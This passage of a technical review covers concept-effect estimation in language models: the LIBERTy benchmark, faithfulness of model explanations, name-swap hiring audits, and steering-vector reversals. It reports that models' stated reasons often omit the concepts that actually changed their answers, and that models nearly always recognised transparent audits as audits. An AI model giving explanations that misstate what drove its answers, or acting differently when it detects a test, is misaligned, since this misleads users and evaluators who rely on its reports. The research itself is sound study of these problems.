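The experiments cover five explained models. Toker and colleagues trained three of them (DeBERTa-v3, T5 and Qwen-2.5) on each dataset and prompted the other two (Llama-3.1 8B and GPT-4o) without further training.

Five of the eight explanation methods look for matches among existing texts. The first compares the predicted labels of the other concepts, and the second compares the predicted probabilities of all the concept values. The other three compare vectors from a neural network: a general sentence encoder, a pretrained DeBERTa, or a DeBERTa trained to predict the dataset's label. All five average over three matches. The remaining methods are LEACE, ConceptSHAP and rewriting by Gemini 1.5 Pro.

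The scores in the table are averages over models and datasets. The error is the mean of the three distances (lower is better). Order-faithfulness has a maximum of 1, and guessing would give about 0.5.

| Method | Error per input | Order-faithfulness per input | Order-faithfulness for whole concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching, DeBERTa trained on the label | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Matching, predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
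| Matching, predicted concept labels | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Matching, general sentence encoder | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Matching, pretrained DeBERTa | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Rewriting | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| LEACE | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| ConceptSHAP | – | – | 0.41 |

The methods rank almost identically whether we evaluate them on individual effects or on averages of those effects. We might have expected this, since a method that predicts individual effects well also predicts their averages well.

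LEACE and rewriting swap places in the last column, but the comparison is uneven because LEACE ran only on the symptom posts and the three trained models. On those cases, rewriting has a slightly lower error per input than LEACE (0.59 against 0.65) and about the same order-faithfulness (0.47 against 0.46), but it ranks whole concepts much worse (0.43 against 0.62). Rewriting puts only about four more of the 21 pairs of symptoms in the wrong order, so this is weak evidence that the better method depends on the level at which effects are measured.

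The per-input and whole-concept scores disagree more clearly for GPT-4o on the job applications. Of the six methods tested there, matching with the trained DeBERTa has the highest order-faithfulness per input (0.65) but the lowest for whole concepts (0.64).

#### Effects that cancel in the reference ranking

The reference ranking of whole concepts can miss effects of opposite sign, and the equations for the nurses contain such a case. The score that determines the label is

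$$0.5\,(G + D) - 0.2\,(A + R + L + T + S) + 0.8 + \varepsilon_Y$$

where *D* is the department, *L* the licence, *T* the years of nursing and *S* the seniority. Raising race by one step on its numerical scale lowers the score directly by 0.2. It also moves roughly 40% of the nurses up one step on the department scale, which adds 0.5. The score therefore rises by 0.3 for about 40% of the nurses and falls by 0.2 for the other 60%, and these changes average out to about zero. (Race also influences licence and seniority, which makes the full average slightly negative.)

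A model that followed these equations perfectly would react to race in many interviews, but the reference ranking would still place race low. The benchmark's sensitivity scores avoid this problem because they treat each text separately.

Toker and colleagues list the top three concepts in three cases. These are gender, department and age for Qwen-2.5 on the interviews; light sensitivity, facial pain and dizziness for DeBERTa on the symptom posts; and work experience, education and race for GPT-4o on the job applications. Ranking by sensitivity score gives the same three concepts in the same order in each case. Cancellation may still have affected concepts further down the list, such as race in the interviews.

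### Why rewriting wins on reviews and loses here

In Gat and colleagues' tests on *CEBaB*, the average error, calculated from the same three distances, was between 0.28 and 0.32 for rewriting and between 0.52 and 0.70 for matching with a single match. On *LIBERTy*, rewriting had an error of 0.55, and every matching method had a lower error.

Toker and colleagues attribute the reversal to a problem with human-written references, which is that a rewriting method can score well on *CEBaB* by imitating how people edit. In *LIBERTy*, the references depend on the equations, which the rewriting model doesn't know. Matching has smaller errors because it uses texts that came from the same process as the references.

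Matching can be very accurate when the pool of available texts contains the right one. When Gat and colleagues added the human edits to this pool, the error of their own matching method fell from 0.52 to 0.09, well below that of rewriting.

The results on the symptom posts are harder to reconcile with this account. Rewriting does worst on this dataset, with an error of 0.67 and an order-faithfulness of 0.36. If it failed because the language model lacked the hidden equations, it should do best here, because only light sensitivity and nasal congestion affect another symptom, the headache. Changing a fever, for example, requires no guess about what else would change. For Llama-3.1 the order-faithfulness is 0.10, far lower than guessing would give, which suggests a systematic problem. The prompt may have contributed. It included an instruction for Gemini to keep the causes of the target concept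 fixed, and the cause of every symptom is the disease, so Gemini may have rewritten a symptom while keeping the post typical of the same disease.

Matching by concept labels is also a problem for the explanation. It requires the other concepts to agree, so it keeps an applicant's education fixed when gender changes, although under the equations education may change too. Despite ignoring these knock-on effects, it has a lower error than rewriting on the job applications (0.46 against 0.52) and the interviews (0.41 against 0.47).

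The style of the texts may also matter. The three trained models were trained on texts that GPT-4o wrote from scratch, and they may behave differently on texts that Gemini has edited. GPT-4o, when it is the model being explained, had no such training. For GPT-4o, rewriting has the lowest error of any method on the job applications, 0.43 against 0.50 for the best matching method, and about the same error as label matching on the interviews. But on the symptom posts, rewriting does far worse than matching for GPT-4o too, so style can't be the whole explanation.

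The matching methods also averaged over three texts, whereas the description of rewriting mentions only one. This difference is probably a minor factor. In the *CEBaB* experiments, using ten texts instead of one lowered the error of label matching from 0.58 to 0.49 and the error of rewriting with examples in the prompt from 0.30 to 0.28.

The choice of prompt also mattered little. Toker and colleagues say that the best of the four prompts they tried on the job applications was the one that holds the causes fixed and lists the affected concepts. But in their results, the prompt they describe as holding everything else fixed had a lower error, 0.54 against 0.57. With either prompt, rewriting has a much larger error than the best matching method, whose error for the same three models is 0.28.

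#### Does it matter that the texts are synthetic?

The equations are invented and can be criticized as unrealistic, since they make education depend on the sum of race, age and gender codes. Toker and colleagues reply that an explanation has to describe the explained model, not the world, so the graph only needs to allow precise interventions.

This reply works for the reference effects, because the difference between the model's outputs on two texts is exact however the texts were produced. It works less well for the comparison of methods, because some methods rely on knowledge of the real world. If a program changes an applicant's race from Black to Asian, the equation adds 1.2 to the sum that determines education, so the applicant usually gains at least one degree level. A language model that left education unchanged would be wrong by the standard of this benchmark, but it might be closer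 to the truth for a real applicant. The benchmark thus removes an advantage that rewriting may have on real texts, while *CEBaB* may give rewriting an undeserved advantage.

The ranking of the matching methods may also not hold for real texts. Matching with an encoder trained on the label is the best method on *LIBERTy*. On *CEBaB*, Gat and colleagues tested a sentence encoder trained to predict the star rating, and with a single match its error was 0.66, the same as for random matching. A plausible reason is that such an encoder will tend to find reviews with a similar rating, so the explained model's output hardly changes and the predicted effect is too small. The same problem could have occurred on *LIBERTy*, but judging by the scores, it did not. Toker and colleagues suggest that training on the label gives the encoder representations suited to the task, but this would apply to both benchmarks,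 so it would not explain the difference.

The two benchmarks differ in text length, number of concepts, task and language models, so comparing them can't show which difference caused the reversal. Asking people to edit a few hundred of the synthetic texts and scoring every method against both kinds of reference would test the explanation directly.

### How strongly each model reacts to each concept

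The table gives the sensitivity scores of Toker and colleagues, averaged over pairs of texts. A score is 0 if a model never reacts to a concept and 2 if every change to the concept moves all the probability from one class to another. The last column gives the effect on the true label in the equations. If Toker and colleagues calculated this effect in the same way, the value of 0.48 for race means a change of race alters the true label for 24% of the nurses.

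| Concept | DeBERTa-v3 | T5 | Qwen-2.5 | Llama-3.1 | GPT-4o | True label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews: race | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Interviews: gender | 1.19 | 0.74 | 1.31 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 1.27 |
| Interviews: age | 0.76 | 0.51 | 1.05 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 1.15 |
| Interviews: department | 0.60 | 0.57 | 1.31 | 0.23 | 1.20 | 1.23 |
| Applications: race | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.64 |
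| Applications: gender | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Applications: age | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| Applications: education | 1.30 | 1.14 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.68 | 1.36 |
| Applications: experience | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.76 | 0.38 | 0.73 | 0.87 |

If the three trained models have learned the task well, they should reproduce the effects in the equations. Toker and colleagues find that Qwen-2.5 comes closest overall. On the interviews, its scores differ from the true ones by 0.10 on average, compared with 0.23 for DeBERTa. On the job applications, DeBERTa is slightly closer (0.18 against 0.22). All three models underestimate the effect of age there, and DeBERTa and T5 almost ignore work experience. The scores ignore direction, so a model could match the true value while moving its predictions the wrong way.

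Most demographic concepts affect the predictions of Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o less than those of the trained models. Toker and colleagues attribute this to deliberate choices developers make in the training that shapes a model's behaviour before release. This explanation is more plausible because the prompt for the job applications included an instruction for GPT-4o to use both the professional and the demographic information in each statement.

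The details fit the explanation less well. Llama-3.1 reacts weakly to all seven concepts in the interviews, including the nurse's department, with scores between 0.21 and 0.23. These similar scores could reflect its reaction to incidental rewording, since positive and negative changes can't cancel when absolute values are taken for each text. The benchmark can't easily measure this background level because regenerating a text with the same concept values returns the same text.

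GPT-4o has a score of 0.72 for race in the interviews, the highest of the five models and higher than the true value. The prompt for this dataset listed race among the factors linked to violence at work, which may have made the model more sensitive to it. On the job applications, GPT-4o's scores average 54% of the true values, both for race, gender and age and for education, experience, volunteering and certificates. GPT-4o was not trained on this data, so its scores need not follow the equations exactly, but by this rough measure it is no less sensitive to demographic concepts than to professional ones.

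These scores also measure total effects. When an applicant's race changes, the education in the statement often changes too, so a score of 0.42 for race does not mean that GPT-4o discriminates by race. To find out how much of the score comes from race itself, an analyst would need pairs that change race but keep education fixed. To test the effect of the developers' training, the analyst would need to run the same pairs through a version of the model from before that training.

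## Variation across inputs in language models

The sensitivity scores for GPT-4o in *LIBERTy* are averages over many texts, so they don't show whether race changes every answer a little or a few answers a great deal. To find out, some researchers edit one concept in a prompt and compare the model's answers to the two versions, one input at a time. Others keep the prompt fixed and use steering, which shifts the model's internal activations in a direction that seems to represent a concept. With either method, the effect on one input can have the opposite sign to the average effect. Random sampling makes these effects harder to measure, because a model's answer can change between two runs of the same prompt.

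### The effect of a concept on one question

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, asked whether the reasons language models give for their answers are what influenced those answers. Like Abraham and colleagues, they measured individual effects, in this case the effect of each concept on the answer to each question. They used 30 questions from a test of social bias, in which the model has to choose between two people based on little evidence, and 30 questions from medical licensing exams.

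GPT-4o listed the concepts in each question and wrote the edited versions. In some versions it removed a concept. In the bias test, it also swapped the concept between the two people, so that the rich man became the poor man and the other way round. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet then answered every version 50 times, which came to 14,900 answers per model for the bias test alone. The effect of a concept *C* on a question *x* is

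$$\mathrm{CE}(x, C) = \frac{1}{|\mathbb{C}'|} \sum_{c'} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(P(Y \mid x_{c \to c'}) \,\Vert\, P(Y \mid x)\right)$$

Here *P*(*Y* | *x*) is the distribution of the model's answers, and the sum runs over the alternative values of the concept. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D<sub>KL</sub> is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. The edits are supposed to keep every other concept fixed, so the sum measures a direct effect.

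The table gives the effects of an identity concept on three questions from the bias test. All three questions also let the model answer that there isn't enough information.

| Question | Concept | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is generally incompetent? | Wealth | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Who was acting calmly and reasonably? | Gender | 0.07 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Who is productive? | Disability | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

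For GPT-4o, the largest of these effects is about twenty times the smallest. Matton and colleagues picked these questions as illustrations, so the range doesn't show how much the effects typically differ.

The divergence doesn't show the direction of an effect, so we have to look at the answers themselves to find it. If a model chooses person A half of the time, an edit that raises this share to 70% and one that lowers it to 30% both have an effect of 0.08. In the question about incompetence, both GPT models were more likely to choose a man asking for help with a recipe when he was rich than when he was poor, which goes against the stereotype. In another question, about who was trying to buy drugs, both were more likely to choose the person asking about prices when that person was a Black man rather than a White woman, which follows the stereotype. GPT-4o's probability more than tripled.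 If we counted effects as positive when they agree with the stereotype and negative when they don't, these effects would partly cancel in an average. However, the drug question doesn't isolate race, because GPT-4o also changed the person's gender when it wrote the edited version.

Swapping a concept and removing it can also have very different effects. GPT-4o chose the person asking about prices 8% of the time in the original drug question and 95% of the time with the identities removed. Matton and colleagues attribute such changes to safety training, which makes models decline to choose between people from different social groups. A large concept effect in this test can therefore mean that the model avoided a biased answer, and the single number in the table doesn't distinguish this from bias.

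### Sharing information across questions

Estimates from 50 answers are noisy. If a model chooses person A with probability 0.5, the share of A in 50 answers has a standard error of 7 percentage points, and the difference between two such shares has a standard error of 10 points. Because the divergence can't be negative, this noise raises it on average. Two batches of 50 answers from the same distribution over three options differ by about 0.04 on average if none of the options is rare, so the values of 0.02 and 0.03 in the table are no evidence of an effect.

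Matton and colleagues reduce the noise by combining information from different questions. They begin with a regression for each edit:

$$\ln \frac{P(Y = y)}{P(Y = y_b)} = \alpha_y + \beta_y I$$

*I* is 0 for the original question and 1 for the edited one, and *y<sub>b</sub>* is the answer that the others are compared with. The intercept α<sub>y</sub> describes the answers to the original question, and β<sub>y</sub> is the effect of the edit on the log odds of answer *y*.

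The next step links the regressions. Every concept belongs to a category *K*, which is behaviour, context or identity in the bias test, and the model assumes that all the effects in a category come from the same bell curve:

$$\beta_y \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma_K)$$

The width σ<sub>K</sub> is the typical size of an effect in that category. Matton and colleagues estimate it from the answers to all 30 questions, initially treating all values between 0 and 100 as equally likely. A sampling algorithm estimates all the quantities together. They then convert the estimated log odds back into probabilities, compute the divergence, and report its mean and a 90% credible interval.

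For example, suppose a model chooses A over B in 25 of 50 answers to the original question and in 32 of 50 answers to the edited one. The log odds rise from 0 to 0.58, with a standard error of 0.41. If effects in this category typically have a size of 2, the pooled estimate keeps 96% of the measured effect, or 0.55. If they typically have a size of 0.2, it keeps only 19%, or 0.11, and treats the rest as noise.

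The bell curve is centred on zero, so pooling moves each effect towards zero rather than towards its category's average. Pooling towards the average can turn a negative estimate into a positive one, as in the earlier example of the noise subgroups. Matton and colleagues avoid this because they expect a concept's effects to be similar in size but not always in sign. For example, gender may matter in many questions about job candidates but favour a different candidate in each.

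This also limits what we can learn about heterogeneity from σ<sub>K</sub>, which would be about 1 if every effect in a category were +1, and also if half were +1 and half −1. The categories are broad, too. GPT-4o first proposed 40 for the bias test, and Matton and colleagues merged them into three because most had too few concepts to share information. The statistical model therefore assigns race, gender, wealth and disability the same typical effect size, although race appears in only 6 of the 30 questions.

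To estimate how much an edit's effect varies across questions, an analyst can subtract the variance due to sampling noise from the measured variance, as with rewording noise. Suppose the effect on the probability of choosing A has a standard deviation of 0.15 across questions, and the probabilities before and after the edit are each close to 0.5 and estimated from 50 answers. Sampling alone would then give a variance of 2 × 0.25 / 50 = 0.01. Subtracting this from the measured variance of 0.15² = 0.0225 leaves 0.0125, a standard deviation of about 0.11. Collecting more answers per question reduces the sampling noise but doesn't remove the noise from wording, because each edited question exists in only one version.

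#### Explanations that fit some questions and not others

Matton and colleagues then count how often the model's explanations cite each concept as a reason. Within each question, their faithfulness score is the correlation between these counts and the concepts' effects, so it is 1 if the explanations cite concepts in proportion to their influence.

GPT-4o scored 0.56 over the whole bias test. It scored −0.34 on the question about incompetence, because its explanations always cited what the two men were doing, which hardly affected the answer, and never their wealth, which did affect it. It scored 0.80 on the question about productivity. The intervals for single questions are wide because each question has only three concepts. They run from −0.92 to 0.28 for the incompetence question and from 0.21 to 1.00 for the productivity question. Five of the 30 questions had a clear correct answer, such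 as who stayed in the car when the text states who was in the driver's seat. All three models averaged 0.95 on those five.

Faithfulness was lower on the medical questions, between 0.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.50 for GPT-3.5. In a case about a cheerleader who had collapsed, removing her mental state on arrival changed Claude's answers more than removing any other concept did, with an effect of 0.32, but none of its explanations mentioned it. Nearly all mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07. A doctor using the explanation to check this answer would have looked at the wrong evidence, and the model's average score would not have shown which answers had this problem.

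### Hiring decisions that flip in both directions

Audits with paired prompts usually change only the name on an application. Few publish enough to show both the average effect and how many decisions the change flips in each direction, but *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) does. The study used about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States, with four pairs of invented applicants for each. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black one. Each of 14 models had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether the applicant should get a phone screening, with the temperature set to zero to remove sampling randomness.

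The table gives the results for three of the models. A positive gap means that White or male names received more callbacks. For Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-31B, the split can be calculated from the gap and the total number of pairs with different decisions.

| Model | Comparison | Average gap (percentage points) | "Yes" only for the White or male name | "Yes" only for the Black or female name | Pairs with different decisions |
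|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Race | +2.12 | 4.0% | 1.8% | 5.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Gender | +1.92 | 3.6% | 1.7% | 5.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Race | −3.01 | 6.1% | 9.1% | 15.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Race | −0.67 | 0.8% | 1.5% | 2.3% |

In GPT-3.5-turbo, changing the name altered nearly three times as many decisions as one would infer from the model's average gap. In Llama-3.1-8B, it altered five times as many as one would infer from that model's average gap, and in 6.1% of the pairs the decision changed in the opposite direction to the average.

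Gao and colleagues describe GPT-5.4-mini as neutral, with a race gap of −0.14 points. But it must have decided differently on at least 2.3% of the pairs, because that was the rate for Gemma-4-31B, the lowest of any model released since 2024. Since the gap is so small, at least 1% of the pairs must have flipped in each direction. The paper's significance test, McNemar's, compares the numbers of flips in the two directions, so it would find no significant gap in a model with 3,000 flips each way.

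They instead stress that the direction of the average changed between generations of models. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White and male names, while the models released since 2024 either favoured Black and female names or showed no significant gap on average. The evidence for the newer models covers eight companies, but the claim about the older generation depends on a single model.

The counts don't show how many of the flips are due to race. The two applicants in a pair have different first names and surnames, and a name may affect the prediction for reasons unrelated to race, such as its length or a famous person who shares it. If these other effects are equally likely to favour either applicant, they would add about the same number of flips in both directions. For GPT-3.5-turbo, 953 pairs favoured the White name and 443 the Black name. Race might then explain only the difference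 of 510 pairs, and the other effects might explain the remaining 886. The data are equally compatible with race helping some Black applicants and harming many more. Replacing one White name with another on the same applications would show how many flips happen when race stays the same.

An applicant whose callback depended on a first name has reason to complain in either case. But a company needs to know the cause to fix the problem, because correcting the average gap would leave most of the flips in place.

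### Flips that any edit would cause

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, ran this kind of control on medical questions. They swapped the patient's gender in 919 exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of them. When they instead had one sentence of each question paraphrased, the model changed its answer on 14.1% of them.

The two rates don't rule out an effect of gender. If the two sets of flips were independent, the 95% interval for the difference between the rates would run from about −2.4 to +4.0 points, so up to about 37 more questions could flip because of the gender swap. Gender could also push the flipped answers in a consistent direction while paraphrases push them at random, and a flip rate can't detect this. It also misses changes in probability that don't change the answer, such as a drop in the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.85.

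Yang and colleagues therefore compare the full answer distributions. For each prompt, they measure how far the targeted edit moves the distribution and subtract how far a paraphrase moves it. They match the length of the two edits because edits that change more words tend to have larger effects. They then test these differences to see whether the targeted edit changes the answers more than rewording does. To find the direction of the effect, they code each targeted edit as +1 or −1, depending on its direction, and regress the change in the output on this code.

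They reanalysed *MedPerturb*, a benchmark whose creators had concluded that language models react to a patient's gender and writing style when recommending treatment. With the new baseline, only 5 of 120 tests were significant at the usual 5% level, and we would expect about six if the edits did nothing beyond rewording. The same method found a clear gender bias when the model had to infer people's occupations from short biographies, so the lack of results on *MedPerturb* isn't simply because the method never finds anything. The method can still miss a strong effect on a few inputs, because the tests compare averages over all prompts.

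Sampling alone can also cause flips, as in the earlier example of volunteering. If a model chooses one answer with probability 0.92 and another with probability 0.08, two samples will differ about 15% of the time. For *MedPerturb*, Yang and colleagues also ran unchanged prompts repeatedly to measure this variation. An audit that samples one answer per version needs such a check before it can treat any flip as an individual effect.

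Other audits find small average effects but give less information about single cases:

- *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) covers 11 models in ten domains. Changing demographic details flipped 2.2% of the decisions on average, below the 5% that counts as noise in this audit. Adding a hint of authority flipped 5.8%. A flip here is any difference between the two decisions, so a rate of 2.2% is compatible with an average effect anywhere between −2.2 and +2.2 points.
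- Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five models about hiring, lending and medical triage, with applications that differed only in the name. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple testing. Being listed first helped a candidate as much as any demographic difference they measured.

Vohra and Ravikiran also found that the models nearly always identified transparent audits as audits. If a model responds differently to test cases than to real applications, an audit could underestimate both average and individual effects, and adding test cases would not correct this.

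Testing many names on each application gives better estimates for single cases. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) made 80 versions of each résumé, with 40 male and 40 female Indian first names, and had language models score them from 0 to 100. It found no overall difference associated with the names, but examples suggested that there may be differences for particular combinations of model and job. If the scores for one résumé have a standard deviation of 5 points across names, the gender effect estimated from a single pair of names has a standard error of 7.1 points. Averaging over 40 names of each gender reduces this to 1.1 points. Because reactions to particular names average out, the result estimates the effect of gender on that résumé and can be compared with the effect on other résumés.

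Studies outside hiring have also begun to count reactions in both directions. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) tests whether hints in a prompt push a model's moral choices towards a given value. On one set of everyday dilemmas, a hint significantly moved the average choice away from the intended value in only 0.2% of the test conditions. Opposite reactions to individual dilemmas could cancel in those averages, so the paper also counts how often the choice on a dilemma flips and how many of those flips go in the intended direction.

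### Steering with a direction in the activations

Steering doesn't change the text. In the version that most of the studies on reversals use, contrastive activation addition, researchers collect multiple-choice questions in which one answer shows a behaviour, such as agreeing to have one's goals changed, and the other doesn't. They append each answer to the question in turn, record the model's activations at one layer, and average the differences:

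$$v = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[a(x_i, y_i^+) - a(x_i, y_i^-)\right]$$

Here *a* stands for the activations, and *y*<sup>+</sup> and *y*<sup>−</sup> are the answers with and without the behaviour. To steer the model on a new question, they add λ*v* to its activations at that layer, where λ sets the strength. The effect on question *i* is the change in the gap between the scores of the two answers:

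$$\Delta_i = m_i^{\text{steered}} - m_i^{\text{unsteered}}, \qquad m_i = \mathrm{logit}(y_i^+) - \mathrm{logit}(y_i^-)$$

The model computes these scores directly, so the effect contains no sampling noise. The new question is not edited either, so rewording adds no noise. Any difference in effect between two questions is therefore a real difference in how the model responds to the vector.

However, adding a vector is different from changing a concept in the text. Adding a "bad food" direction to a sentiment classifier could produce activations that no real review would cause. Many of the behaviours in these experiments, such as willingness to have one's goals altered, are also tendencies of the model rather than properties of the input, so we can't edit them in a question the way we can edit the food in a review. A steering experiment can therefore show that the model's response to one direction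 varies, but not that the effect of a concept in a prompt varies as much.

### Questions that move the wrong way

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, were the first to report how steering affects single inputs. They tested two chat models, Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and Qwen 1.5 (14 billion), on 40 datasets. For each question, they steered the model at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a line to the score gap as a function of strength. A positive slope means the vector works as intended on that question.

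In every dataset, the slopes varied widely and some were negative. On several datasets, almost half of the questions were anti-steerable, meaning that steering had the opposite of the intended effect.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, repeated the analysis for Llama 2 on 36 datasets, with 250 training questions and 500 test questions each. They made the vectors using seven types of training prompt, which differed in whether they included instructions or examples. Averaged over all datasets, the vectors from each prompt type moved the model in the intended direction, but steering had the opposite effect on about a third of the questions. This share ranged from 29% to 43% across prompt types and from 3% to 50% across datasets. On the six datasets that were hardest to steer, steering had the opposite effect on about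 half of the questions, and the average effect was negative for some prompt types.

If the individual effects were normally distributed and a third of them were negative, their mean would be 0.43 standard deviations above zero. The standard deviation across questions would then be more than twice the mean effect, so the mean would poorly predict the effect on any one question.

The share of reversals doesn't reflect their size, so a question counts as reversed even if its score gap falls by only 0.01. Even a larger fall may not matter in practice. If the gap drops from 5.0 to 4.5, the probability of the intended answer drops only from 99.3% to 98.9%. The two studies also define a reversal differently. If the gap falls whether the vector is added or subtracted, the slope that Tan and colleagues fit would be close to zero, but Braun and colleagues would count the question as reversed because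 they compare λ = 1 with no steering.

### What predicts a reversal

Tan and colleagues found that part of the variation depends on the format of the question. The intended answer was labelled A in some questions and B in others, and in some datasets it also varied between "Yes" and "No". They balanced these labels when they made the vectors, but in many datasets it was still easier to steer towards one label than the other. The labels explained much of the variance between questions in some datasets, but in others most of the variance was unexplained.

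This can happen in a simplified model where the layers after the intervention turn activations into scores linearly. The vector then raises the score of A relative to B by the same amount *s* for every question. If A is the intended answer in half of the questions, the effect on the intended answer's relative score is +*s* in that half and −*s* in the other, so the average is zero. The vector can favour the answer that shows the behaviour in both halves only if the later layers combine it with the content of the options.

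Now suppose that the vector does both, adding 0.3 to the score of the answer with the behaviour and 0.8 to the score of "Yes". The effect is +1.1 when "Yes" is the intended answer and −0.5 when "No" is. The average is 0.3, but the effect is negative on half of the questions. The label is a moderator, like the type of venue in the "lively and loud" example, except that it has nothing to do with the concept. Asking each question with the labels both ways round and averaging the two effects would remove this part of the variation.

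Steerability also depends on the behaviour being steered. Tan and colleagues found that datasets that were easy to steer in Llama 2 tended to be easy to steer in Qwen 1.5 too, with a rank correlation of 0.77. They conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. They compared only two models, so this may not hold for others.

Braun and colleagues looked for the cause in the activations. For each training question, they took the difference between the activations with and without the behaviour, then averaged these differences to get the steering vector. In some datasets, the individual differences point in nearly the same direction as the vector. In others, they are scattered, with some almost at right angles to it, so the average may represent none of them. Steering had larger effects and fewer reversals in datasets where the differences agreed more.

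Their other predictor is how well the vector separates the two groups of activations. They project all activations onto the line through the two group averages and compute

$$d' = \frac{|\mu_+ - \mu_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2\right)}}$$

which is the distance between the averages divided by the typical spread within a group. Datasets with a higher *d′* were also easier to steer. Both predictors are measured on training data, so a researcher can check them before steering anything. However, they describe whole datasets. They can warn that many questions will be reversed but can't identify which ones.

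More training data would probably not help much. Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), used 250 training questions and shows that the vector for most datasets hardly changes after about 150. Braun argues that steering is unreliable when a single direction is too simple to represent the behaviour. The earlier paper supports this with its finding that vectors made from the same questions with different kinds of prompt worked about equally well, even though some were nearly at right angles (cosine similarity as low as 0.07). If each behaviour had a single direction, vectors that work equally well should mostly point the same way.

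#### Later experiments on steering

The link between separation and steering success may not hold more widely. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025) tested 50 behaviours, including personality traits and impersonations of public figures, and found that measures of separation did not predict how well steering worked. Expression of a trait rose with the strength of the vector up to a point and then fell. The two results may differ because the behaviours were not the same, or because the later experiments tuned the strength, while Braun and colleagues mostly used λ = 1.

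*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) offers a possible explanation for such exceptions. A model's activations can separate a concept clearly along a direction that hardly affects the output, so steering along that direction does little. The paper treats the path from the activations to the output as approximately linear, so the effect of steering depends on how much of the added direction reaches the scores of the possible answers. This approximation can help predict which concepts are steerable on average. However, it predicts the same shift in scores for every prompt, so it can't explain why steering has the intended effect on one prompt and the opposite effect on another.

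In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), about a quarter of the prompts showed no meaningful change at normal steering strengths. A strength of 8 almost always changed the scores, but the answers often became incoherent or drifted off topic. The paper also uses the term "anti-steerable", but for prompts that resist steering rather than prompts that move the wrong way, so this proportion is not comparable with the third that Braun and colleagues found.

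Using the same steering strength and layer for all inputs may cause some of these failures. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) steered three small open models on 150 concepts and 50 prompts at various strengths and classified the results as too little steering, successful steering or too much steering. On two of the models, vectors from one method needed strengths about 20 times as large as vectors from another to have a similar effect. A prompt that seems unresponsive at one strength may respond at another. *Where to Steer* (2026) describes a method that chooses the layer separately for each input, because the best layer can differ between inputs. Some of the reversals at a fixed layer may therefore be caused by the procedure rather than the concept.

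*Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) identifies 15 combinations of model and concept in which a direction detects the concept very well, but adding it makes the model express the concept less on average. Reversing the sign of selected directions made an existing steering method up to 138% more effective. This works for a vector that fails consistently, but if a vector moves two thirds of the questions the right way and one third the wrong way, reversing its sign would roughly swap the two groups.
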